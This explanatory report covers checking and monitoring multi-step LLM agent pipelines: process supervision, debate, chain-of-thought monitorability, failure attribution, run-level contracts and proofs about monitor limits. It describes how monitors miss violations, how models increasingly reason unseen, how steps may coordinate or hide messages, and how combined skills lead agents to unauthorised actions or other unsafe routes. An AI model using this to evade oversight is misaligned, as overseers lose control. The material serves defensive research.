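Splitting accounts for only part of these gains. The original version already had two steps, and adding worked examples to the prompt accounted for 14 of the 31 points gained in the third task. Much of the rest came from helping older models handle long papers, which newer models can often read in one call.

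More importantly, the supervisor was a developer who always had the right answer. The study is therefore good evidence that splitting a program into steps makes it easier to debug, but it did not test whether people can supervise work they could not judge as a whole.

Reppert and colleagues feared that training on results would outperform supervision of the process and eventually "crush" it. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did later learn mainly from rewards for correct final answers.

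### Feedback on each step

Feedback on individual steps can also be used to train models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, which scores another model's solutions. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. For process supervision, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

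The process-based model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with a separate *p* for each step. When the model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, the solution it chose was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-based model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

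The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, with the large process-based model doing the labelling instead of humans. Feedback on steps was better at every amount of data. They think this is because a "wrong" label on a long solution does not show where the mistake is, so the model has to infer its location. An earlier study of primary-school mathematics had found little difference in final accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's smaller amount of step feedback.

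The test is now easy. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, even the small gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of a sample of it in one call. The result about feedback may still hold, but the labellers could see the correct final answers, so this study did not test supervision beyond the supervisors' own ability either. Lightman and colleagues also left open whether their finding extends to subjects other than mathematics, since in mathematics a single line is often right or wrong regardless of who reads it.

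### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Checking a step reveals little about an answer that did not depend on it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether splitting a question makes reasoning more faithful.

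One example question asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one reply. With factored decomposition, it answers "When was The Shins formed?" and "When was Paramore formed?" in separate calls, then combines the answers in another. With a third method, the model writes the same kind of subquestions but answers them all in one reply.

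The researchers asked one Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one reply | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
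| Points of accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The suggestion test is the clearer evidence. The suggestion often changed the model's answer but never appeared in its written reasoning, so a reader who checked only that reasoning would have missed the cause. A call that receives only a subquestion does not include the suggestion, so separate calls reduced this effect, but they did not eliminate it.

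The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret because, if the answer stays the same, the model may have either ignored its written reasoning or noticed and corrected the mistake. A final step that depends heavily on earlier steps also passes on their errors.

Reppert and colleagues point out that if the last call had no other information from which to work out an answer, the written reasoning must have contributed to it. The filing pipeline doesn't meet this condition because its writing step also needs the revenue table, as the previous section explained. The step could therefore take a figure from the table without using the extraction record. Checking every figure in the draft against the record restores most of the link between the two.

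### When nobody can find the flawed step

Some tasks split into more steps than anyone can check. Debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, is meant to avoid checking them all. Two models defend different answers, break their arguments into smaller claims, and keep breaking down one disputed claim until it is simple enough for a human judge to evaluate. The hope was that an honest debater would lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

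In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this method with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting the range further does not help, because almost every smaller claim is true.

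A judge could probably see through this example, since factoring is known to be hard. But Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater makes many reasonable-sounding claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. Some of these claims are probably false, but neither side can tell which.

Checking steps at random is little use against such an argument. If it has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 50 steps has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no flaw in those steps would raise the probability that it is sound only to 51%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

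The problem disappears if a reliable checker can examine every step. The filing pipeline has only four steps, and Lean's kernel checked all the intermediate theorems in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A chain of thousands of steps that only a judge model can assess is more worrying. In some of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to decide correctly. An error can also go unnoticed in a long chain without anyone intending it, as when mathematicians accept a faulty proof for years.

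Debate researchers have since designed a protocol in which one model splits up a claim and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that honest debaters can win under this protocol without much more computation than dishonest ones, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. This answers part of the objection, but other researchers doubt that we can learn much from the proof about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice when tasks are split up.

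### Work that the model does not write down

Even a short pipeline may reveal little about what happened inside each step. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity for it might be fragile.

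Recent evidence supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

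One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, reports that the difficulty of the mathematics problems models can solve without written working rose from about 6 minutes of a strong student's time to about 40.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that when a base model, which has only learned to predict text, makes better predictions, the models built from it reason better without writing out their steps. The researchers call their measurements imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

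This trend strengthens one argument for splitting a task. If a single call did all the work of the filing pipeline without visible reasoning, an auditor would have only the report. With four steps, the auditor also has the extraction record and the growth rate, however little the models wrote before producing them. (Whether steps can hide messages in such outputs is a separate problem.)

But a step can now also contain more unseen work. The model in the extraction step might find an original and a restated figure, choose one, and return it without indicating that there was a choice. Asking the model to explain its answer would not solve this, because the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. A safer contract would require every figure that the filing gives for that year, with the evidence for each. A program can then search the filing for a second figure even if the model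 reported only one.

### Finding the step at fault

A complete trace does not guarantee that anyone can find the step that caused a failure. Researchers call this search "failure attribution", which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines as identifying the responsible agent and the step where the failure began, after someone has judged that the run failed. Errors that nobody notices are therefore never attributed.

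Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and having every later step proceed correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

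GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results for two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
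| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The study's best-known results, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. Finding the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a prediction can name the right agent but pick the wrong step within that agent's work.

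Accuracy fell as logs became longer, and was close to zero in logs of 93–130 steps. Even in logs of at most ten steps, GPT-4o, reading one step at a time, found the right step in only 25.5% of cases when it had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which auditors often lack, it found the right step in only 15.3% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

The methods were more useful across many failures. All three correctly identified which agent in the Magentic-One system caused the most failures. A developer could therefore use them to decide which agent to improve, even though the methods can't reliably explain an individual run.

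GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably do better, although the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 brought no consistent improvement in the same study. Models trained specifically for attribution have made clearer progress. *StepFinder* (2026) reports finding the right step more than three times as often as a language model on the more complex logs. If the language model's accuracy was close to Zhang and colleagues' 7–9%, the trained model may still find the right step in only about one failure in four.

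The best result reported in 2026 comes from the model in *ASCon*, which identified the faulty agent in 81.6% of cases and the faulty step in 63.9%. Its main test used different failures, so the gap between the earlier 14.2% and 63.9% does not measure progress. An auditor who relied on the model would still blame the wrong step in more than a third of cases.

Sometimes it is a mistake to look for one faulty step. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) includes poor system design and breakdowns between agents in its failure taxonomy, along with weak checking of results. An extraction contract that doesn't specify scale, for example, is a design fault.

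### How often the first step is to blame

Tracing an error to a step is much easier when the output of every step can be marked. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran 673 multiple-choice questions through eight versions of a three-step pipeline. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered the question after receiving that proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Each step chose a letter, so a program could compare all three choices with the correct one and trace a wrong final answer to the step that introduced the uncorrected mistake.

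The planner's error rate varied widely with the model and the questions, from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams. Later steps repaired some of the planner's mistakes, so these rates are not its share of the pipeline's failures. For AGIEval, the published percentages are enough to work out a minimum for that share.

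| AGIEval, all eight versions (2,104 runs) | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the planner | 377 |
| Wrong answers that the executor or critic corrected | 179 |
| Correct answers that the executor or critic made wrong | 30 |
| Wrong final answers | 228 |

At least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers (87%) began with an error by the planner, since at most 30 can have begun at a later step. (Barrak describes the correction rates as covering all three benchmarks, but they match the AGIEval counts exactly.) This is another reason to check early. But the planner in this pipeline attempted the whole question, so it had more chances to go wrong than a first step that only extracts figures.

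Barrak also credits "accountability" with accuracy gains of up to 36 points over a simpler pipeline. Keeping records can't change an answer by itself, and the accountable version also had defined roles and structured handoffs, which are more likely causes. The best versions were only about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, at 93.5% on AGIEval compared with 92.4%.

Barrak's method needs the correct answers, which a pipeline in real use does not have. Barrak suggests substitutes such as unit tests and models that verify outputs. A contract for each step can also replace the correct answers where code can check the contract.

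An auditor of a fixed pipeline can also test a suspicion by correcting one step's output by hand and rerunning only the later steps, as in Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay. This is more reliable than having a model guess from the log. Suppose the report gives revenue of $540,000, and the auditor adds the missing "thousands" to the extraction record. If the new report gives $540 million, the extraction error caused the wrong figure. If it still gives $540,000, the writing step also has a fault. Because model replies vary, the auditor should rerun the later steps several times with both the original record and the corrected one.

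## Can every step pass its check while the whole run breaks the rules?

Yes, because some rules concern how the steps fit together. Suppose the reviewing step of the filing pipeline passes a draft but suggests a clearer opening. The writing step revises the text, every figure in the new version matches the extraction record, and the program publishes it. Each step has met its contract, but the reviewing step never checked the published version. If the analyst's firm requires a review of everything it publishes, the run has broken that rule.

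An auditor can find this fault in the trace by comparing the published text with the reviewed one. Other rules are harder to audit, because even a complete trace of one run can't show whether a program follows them.

### Allowed actions with a forbidden result

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give four examples of rules that depend on earlier actions:

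- An agent may issue a refund only after it has checked the policy.
- It may not change a file after the money-laundering check on it.
- It may make at most two transfers.
- After reading untrusted text, it needs a new confirmation before it sends anything.

For each of the four rules, a test run broke the rule using only calls that also occur in a permitted run. A guard that judges each call by itself must miss all four violations, because each call is acceptable on its own. A guard that kept track of earlier calls caught all four.

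*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in a working agent. The agent handled a calendar, and the user's consent limited how much it could disclose in total. With Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each individual disclosure was permitted. When a guard compared each action with the purpose of the task, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never did, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. With Gemma-4, the agent never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

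### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

Parts of an agent that are each safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CoSA* using agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. In their example, one skill checks the status of a software deployment, another collects material for reproducing a failure, and a third runs validation steps. Together, these skills can lead an agent to run unauthorised code.

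To isolate the effect of combining skills, the paper includes controls in which the agent had only one of the skills, with the same task, policy, model, tools and permissions. It traces the violations to outputs that lose their restrictions when another skill reuses them. Similarly, a required approval can turn into a mere remark when one step hands off to the next.

A larger comparison covered 288 office tasks, five models and three agent programs. With the original sets of 49–73 skills, 35.0% of runs broke a policy. After the researchers added at most three skills to each set, 58.5% did. Each added skill had passed a security check by itself, but the researchers had designed these skills to interact badly with the others, so the increase does not show how adding ordinary skills would affect the rate. Bad combinations may also have caused some of the violations in the original sets, which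 already had dozens of skills.

Harmful combinations also arise without an attacker. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a group allowed to access stored bank accounts, and another stores the details of an account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

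The researchers tested each pair of updates in four versions of the agent: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair counted only if the first three versions were safe and still did their job. For groups of three updates, all seven smaller combinations had to pass. The researchers also inspected the runs to confirm that the violation came from the combination.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three | Unsafe pairs that got past a monitor |
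|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 | 2 of 157 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested | 0 of 11 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 | 1 of 1,243 |

The rates differ mainly because the benchmarks and the choice of pairs differ, so they don't measure how common such failures are. But they show that when two developers each test a change against the old version of a pipeline, both regression tests can pass even though the version with both changes is unsafe.

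The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With three kinds of component and ten versions of each, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three components, and each new version adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues' monitor records which versions are likely to interact and runs a check only when an action involves all the parts of such a combination. This added 20–33 seconds per task, compared with 81–140 seconds for checking every action.

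### A rule that no single run can break

In the examples so far, an auditor with the full trace of a run could recognise the violation. Pandey and colleagues describe a rule for which this is impossible. A scheduling assistant has to find a time for a team meeting. It may reveal when its user is free, but its choices must not depend on why the user is busy at other times.

| | First run | Second run |
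|---|---|---|
| Free times | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason for a busy time | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Time that the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each run looks perfectly proper, since the assistant offers a time when the user is free and gives no reason. But if the interview caused the different choice, a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could infer something confidential from the time it offers. (Whether steps might use such choices to coordinate is a separate question.)

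A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each run separately. "Publish only reviewed text" is an example, because a pipeline satisfies it if every one of its runs does. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs, and judging it may require comparing them. The calendar rule is a hyperproperty. For any two runs *t* and *t*′, it requires:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

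Here, low(*t*) is the request and other ordinary input, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive information, in this case the full calendar. D keeps only what the assistant may use, which is whether each time is free. The assistant's disclosure is obs(*t*), and α keeps the features that matter to the policy, such as the times offered. The rule therefore requires two runs with the same request and the same free times to offer the same times.

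The filing pipeline could also have such a rule. Suppose an investment firm requires that its reports not depend on whether the client already owns shares in the company. The report for a client who owns shares describes growth of 12.5% as "strong", while the report for a client who doesn't also mentions that half the growth came from buying a competitor. Both reports are accurate, and only comparing them could reveal that the pipeline writes more favourably for clients who own the shares.

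### Why a monitor of single runs cannot enforce it

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, cannot detect any violation of such a rule. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine an assistant that can produce only this run. Its only comparison is between *t* and itself, which gives the same disclosure on both sides, so this assistant follows the rule.
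2. If the monitor raised an alarm at *t*, it would also do so for this assistant. That would be a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore stay silent at *t*. Since *t* could be any run, it must stay silent at every run.
4. An assistant that breaks the rule also produces its runs one at a time. The monitor stays silent at each of them, so it detects nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a more intelligent judge model would not help. It does depend on a strict definition of a false alarm, under which an alarm is false if any rule-abiding assistant could have produced the same run, however unlikely that is. Suppose the assistant's written reasoning mentions the interview just before it chooses 11. An alarm would be reasonable, even though the assistant might have chosen 11 anyway. Such monitors can therefore still be useful, but one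 run can't prove a violation of this kind.

It also doesn't apply to every rule about confidential information. If the assistant writes "not at 9, because of the interview", it has disclosed the reason, and a monitor can detect this in a single run.

Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six protective mechanisms for agents, without running the software. The mechanisms range from human approval of each tool call to systems that track where data came from. None of the six compares runs, so even the strongest two miss the class of violation that requires a comparison, though they cover the paper's other seven classes.

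### How models did on the calendar rule

The researchers then gave the two calendar runs to nine judge models, one action at a time. They repeated each of ten scenarios three times, for 30 trials per judge. Eight judges blocked nothing in these trials, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in three. It also blocked an action in one of 30 harmless trials, so it was probably just slightly more cautious. All nine judges blocked an openly forbidden action every time.

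The judges needed to compare the two runs to detect the violation. When they saw both together, eight of them flagged it in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The published results do not include how often the same judges would flag two harmless runs shown together, which a developer would need to know before using a judge as a monitor.

A separate experiment tested whether a leading model would break the calendar rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 80 scheduling tasks in which only the hidden reason differed between the two conditions, and it never leaked the reason through its choices. It also refused all ten instructions to forward text to an unintended recipient and stayed within the user's consent in ten further tests. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7% for scheduling and 26% each for forwarding and consent.

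The first analysis of the scheduling test reported a leak. The researchers then read the raw replies and found that the model had offered identical times in both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to differ between the replies. Two replies from a language model nearly always differ in some way, so an auditor who compares runs has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

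Pandey and colleagues point out that the model's own behaviour, not a monitor, protected the user in this experiment, so changing the model could remove the protection.

### What the theorem leaves open

To detect such violations, a developer can compare runs or accept false alarms. A metamorphic test compares runs. For the investment firm, the developer would run the pipeline twice on each filing, changing only whether the client owns the shares, and compare the reports.

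Because replies vary between runs, a difference between two reports proves little. Suppose the calendar assistant offers 10 in 60% of runs when the busy time is an ordinary meeting, but in 40% when it is an interview. By the formula for comparing pass rates, an auditor needs about 75 runs with each calendar to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 95 if the auditor doesn't know which way the difference goes. No number of runs can prove that there is no difference, because a difference could always be too small to detect.

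Accepting false alarms can be reasonable if they are rare or easy to review. At the extreme, a monitor could block every disclosure after the assistant reads why its user is busy, which would catch every violation but make the assistant useless.

Prevention is often better than either. If the program gives the model only the free times, the offer can't depend on the reasons. Likewise, the writing step can't favour shareholders if its input doesn't show who owns shares. Withholding information from a step can make its answers worse, as the experiments on handoffs showed, but here the program withholds only what the step must not use.

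The developer can also leave the model no choice. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free time, a monitor can check each run separately, and if every run passes, the calendar rule holds too. The filing pipeline could use a fixed sentence for the growth rate, though the report would read less well.

### Contracts over a whole run

For rules that a single run can break, a contract can cover the entire sequence of actions. Xiao and colleagues write such contracts in linear temporal logic for finite runs, which adds words for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", and *a* U *b* means that *a* holds until *b* happens. The rule that the pipeline must not publish anything before a review has passed becomes

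(¬publish U pass) ∨ G ¬publish.

In words, either the pipeline does not publish until a review passes, or it never publishes. This version would miss the fault at the start of this section, because one successful review permits every later publication. The rule has to start afresh with each draft:

G(draft → ((¬publish U pass) ∨ G ¬publish)).

A revised draft needs its own review. A program translates each formula into a small automaton that updates its state after every action, so the checker doesn't have to reread the whole trace each time.

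Each contract has an assumption, which describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must then do. This follows Meyer's division of responsibility between client and supplier. At any point in a run, the contract has one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed permanently, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee | The data service has delivered an incomplete filing |
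| ACTIVE | Neither part has failed permanently | The writing step has revised the draft, and the review is still to come |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption has not | The pipeline tries to publish the revision without a new review |

The checker tests each call before the program carries it out, so it can block the publication in the last row. It can't block a violation of a duty with no deadline, such as "every draft eventually gets a review". The verdict for that rule stays ACTIVE while the run continues, because the review could still happen, and becomes FAIL if the run ends without one.

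Xiao and colleagues tested their system, ContrAgent, on customer-service tasks in seven fields, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company's procedure permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
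| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a procedure in the prompt, the model became too cautious as the number of rules grew, completing only 18% of the permitted tasks that had ten or more rules. The contracts didn't have this problem. With a weaker model, they still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the prompt's rate fell to 45%. The weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks, though, because blocking wrong actions doesn't make a model more capable.

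The contracts were less complete than the table suggests. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedure, and missed the rest mostly because no contract covered the violation. The checker also treats every rule as equally important. In a separate test, nearly all of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke a rule, usually the one against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Developers should report violations separately for each rule, so that minor ones don't hide serious ones.

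### Checking the plan before the run

A monitor that blocks an unsafe action may leave the agent without a safe alternative. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims, including this one, as weak, but the problem is plausible for any agent that can choose its next step.

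He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address it by having the model write a plan first. Their rules can also compare the details of different calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if it has first confirmed that the customer has not yet flown:

for every cancellation *c*, there is an earlier check *c*′ such that *c*′.reservation = *c*.reservation and *c*′.result = true.

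If the rule didn't require the reservations to match, the agent could check one reservation and cancel another. Other rules follow a value through the run. For example, a rule might require a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. In the filing pipeline, a rule could require every figure in the report to come from an earlier extraction record for the same company and year.

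The model writes its plan in a restricted language, as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path follows the rules. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancels it. No step checks whether the customer has flown, so Dafny rejects the plan before the agent does anything. The model then gets a description of the fault and up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

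The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan gives the agent a permitted way to continue. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Best other method | Soteria | Cost per task, other methods | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32–0.34 | $0.80 |
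| Retail (114) | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.35–0.38 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.90–0.98 | $0.43 |

Soteria costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan after each customer message. It was cheaper on the file tasks, which need only one plan, because the agent wasted fewer steps.

No run with Soteria broke a rule on any of the four models tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results. The monitor was essential to the result, since with verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence for the method, because blocking actions alone can't complete a task.

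Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 to 41 formulas. A language model wrote the first version, and the researchers then compared it with the policy clause by clause. This review is needed because the checker will enforce the wrong rule if a translation is wrong. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, only 25–34% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

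### When do step contracts add up?

Hoare's rule of composition assumes that each step receives exactly what the previous step established, but code between the steps can change or drop something an earlier check relied on.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment. One component approves a transfer to a merchant identified by a short name. The next component replaces the name with an attacker's bank account and signs its output. The last component accepts the valid signature and makes the payment. The signature proves which component chose the account, but not that the account belongs to the merchant.

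They set out seven conditions under which checks on separate steps protect the whole run. The right-hand column shows how each condition applies to the filing pipeline.

| Condition | Filing pipeline |
|---|---|
| A trusted party authorised the task | The analyst's signed request names the company and the place of publication |
| Earlier steps have established what each contract requires | The calculation starts only after both extraction records have passed their gate |
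| Protected fields stay the same, or an independent check confirms the change | If a step converts thousands into dollars, code checks the multiplication |
| No step can increase its own authority, and untrusted text can't set a protected field without specific approval | A sentence in the filing can't add a recipient for the report |
| The final permit covers the exact action | The approval applies to one exact text of the report |
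| The program checks the permit again just before acting | It refuses an approval that has expired or that it has already used |
| Every route to the action passes through this check | No step can email the report directly |

The third condition can enforce the invariant that every figure keeps its unit and year, and the fifth would have stopped the pipeline from publishing the unreviewed revision. Zheng and Yang prove that if all seven conditions hold, every protected action has an unbroken chain of evidence back to the original authorisation, however badly the language model behaves. The proof goes through the chain step by step, as Hoare's does. It assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the components that issue authorisations and confirm changes are trustworthy.

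The researchers' program stopped all 2,560 simulated attacks, completed all 700 harmless tasks, and referred all 200 unclear ones for a decision. The attacks covered 128 combinations of 32 kinds of fault and four fields of work. The best incomplete set-up checked the policy early and tied the permit to the final action, but it didn't check the changes between steps and let through 65.6% of the attacks. When the researchers switched off that check in their own program, 24 of the 128 combinations succeeded again. Leaving one unguarded route to the action had the same effect. Verifying a run took about 4 milliseconds, and the whole process took about 7.

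These tests involved no language model, and Zheng and Yang designed the faults to match their conditions. The results therefore show that the program works as designed, but not how often it would stop a real attacker. An unbroken chain can also carry a false value, such as revenue of $540,000 that a trusted component has wrongly confirmed.

### Does a general impossibility proof rule this out?

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no program can decide for every agent whether it will do something dangerous. The proof uses an agent that runs a program *p* and, if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Deciding whether this agent is safe requires deciding whether *p* will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every *p*.

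They also prove that no guard can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through. In the terms used earlier for oracles, no such guard can be both sound and complete.

Real agents have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle if a program can also recognise the dangerous requests. But even if an agent remembers only ten entries, each with one of ten possible values, a verifier that can only observe its behaviour may need to check more than ten billion situations to be sure. Reading the agent's code doesn't remove this difficulty in the worst case.

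This does not contradict the results for contracts over whole runs, because those systems solve an easier problem. When the pipeline tries to publish a text, a monitor that enforces the publication rule checks a finite record of what has already happened. It doesn't have to predict whether the pipeline will ever try to publish an unreviewed text. Soteria does make predictions, but only about plans in its restricted language, and it doesn't always succeed. In one test on the airline tasks, Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans within the permitted attempts, and Soteria had to rely on its monitor for the other three.

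Like the calendar theorem, the proof about guards does not apply when false alarms are allowed. A guard can block every dangerous program if it may also block harmless ones, for instance by running only programs that people have approved.

Franco and Gershenson's argument applies more strongly when an approved tool can run any program. A Python interpreter may be on the list of permitted tools, but the model decides what code to run in it. A rule that checks the trace for which tools the agent used then provides little information about what the agent did. This could happen in the filing pipeline if the calculation step let the model write and run its own code. The developer can avoid it by using a fixed function for the yearly change, so that the model supplies only two numbers.

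## Can steps coordinate in ways that checks on single steps miss?

A contract covers what a step's output states, but the next step may also respond to the order of the records, the wording of a note, or the choice between two acceptable figures. Steps can become coordinated through these details because they run on the same model, because a developer tuned them together, or because agents deliberately hide information in their messages.

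### Conventions that come with the model

Suppose a filing gives both an original and a restated revenue figure for 2024, and the contract doesn't specify which to use. The extraction step uses the restated one. The reviewing step runs on the same model, makes the same choice, and passes the draft. If the analyst wanted the original figure, both steps have made the same error, the kind of correlated error that weakens voting. Even if the restated figure is acceptable, the pipeline now depends on an unwritten convention. If the developer moves the reviewing step to a model that tends to use original figures, that step will start rejecting drafts even though the extraction step hasn't changed.

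Models share such conventions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared over 20 models with people on coordination games, in which players must make matching choices without communicating. The main group of models matched each other more often than people did when the instruction was simply to pick an answer, but people did better on one of the two sets of questions when the instruction was to coordinate. Models from the same family matched especially often. More reasoning didn't help, which suggests that the matches come from shared habits, such as choosing the first option, rather than from predicting the other player's choice. Experiments with games don't show how often shared conventions affect real handoffs between steps.

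### Reliance on things the contract leaves out

Developers often tune a whole pipeline at once. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) tune for the quality of the final result because pipelines often lack labelled answers for their intermediate steps. This rewards any combination of steps that produces good results, including one in which a step relies on something outside its contract.

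For example, the extraction step may always list the latest year first, although the schema allows either order. An optimiser could then settle on a calculation prompt that treats the first record as the current year. Every test passes until a new model lists the earlier year first, and the pipeline reports growth of 12.5% as a fall of 11.1%. A developer could find this assumption by reading the prompt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) describes a method that tunes the prompts first and then the model's weights, and nobody can find such an assumption by reading weights.

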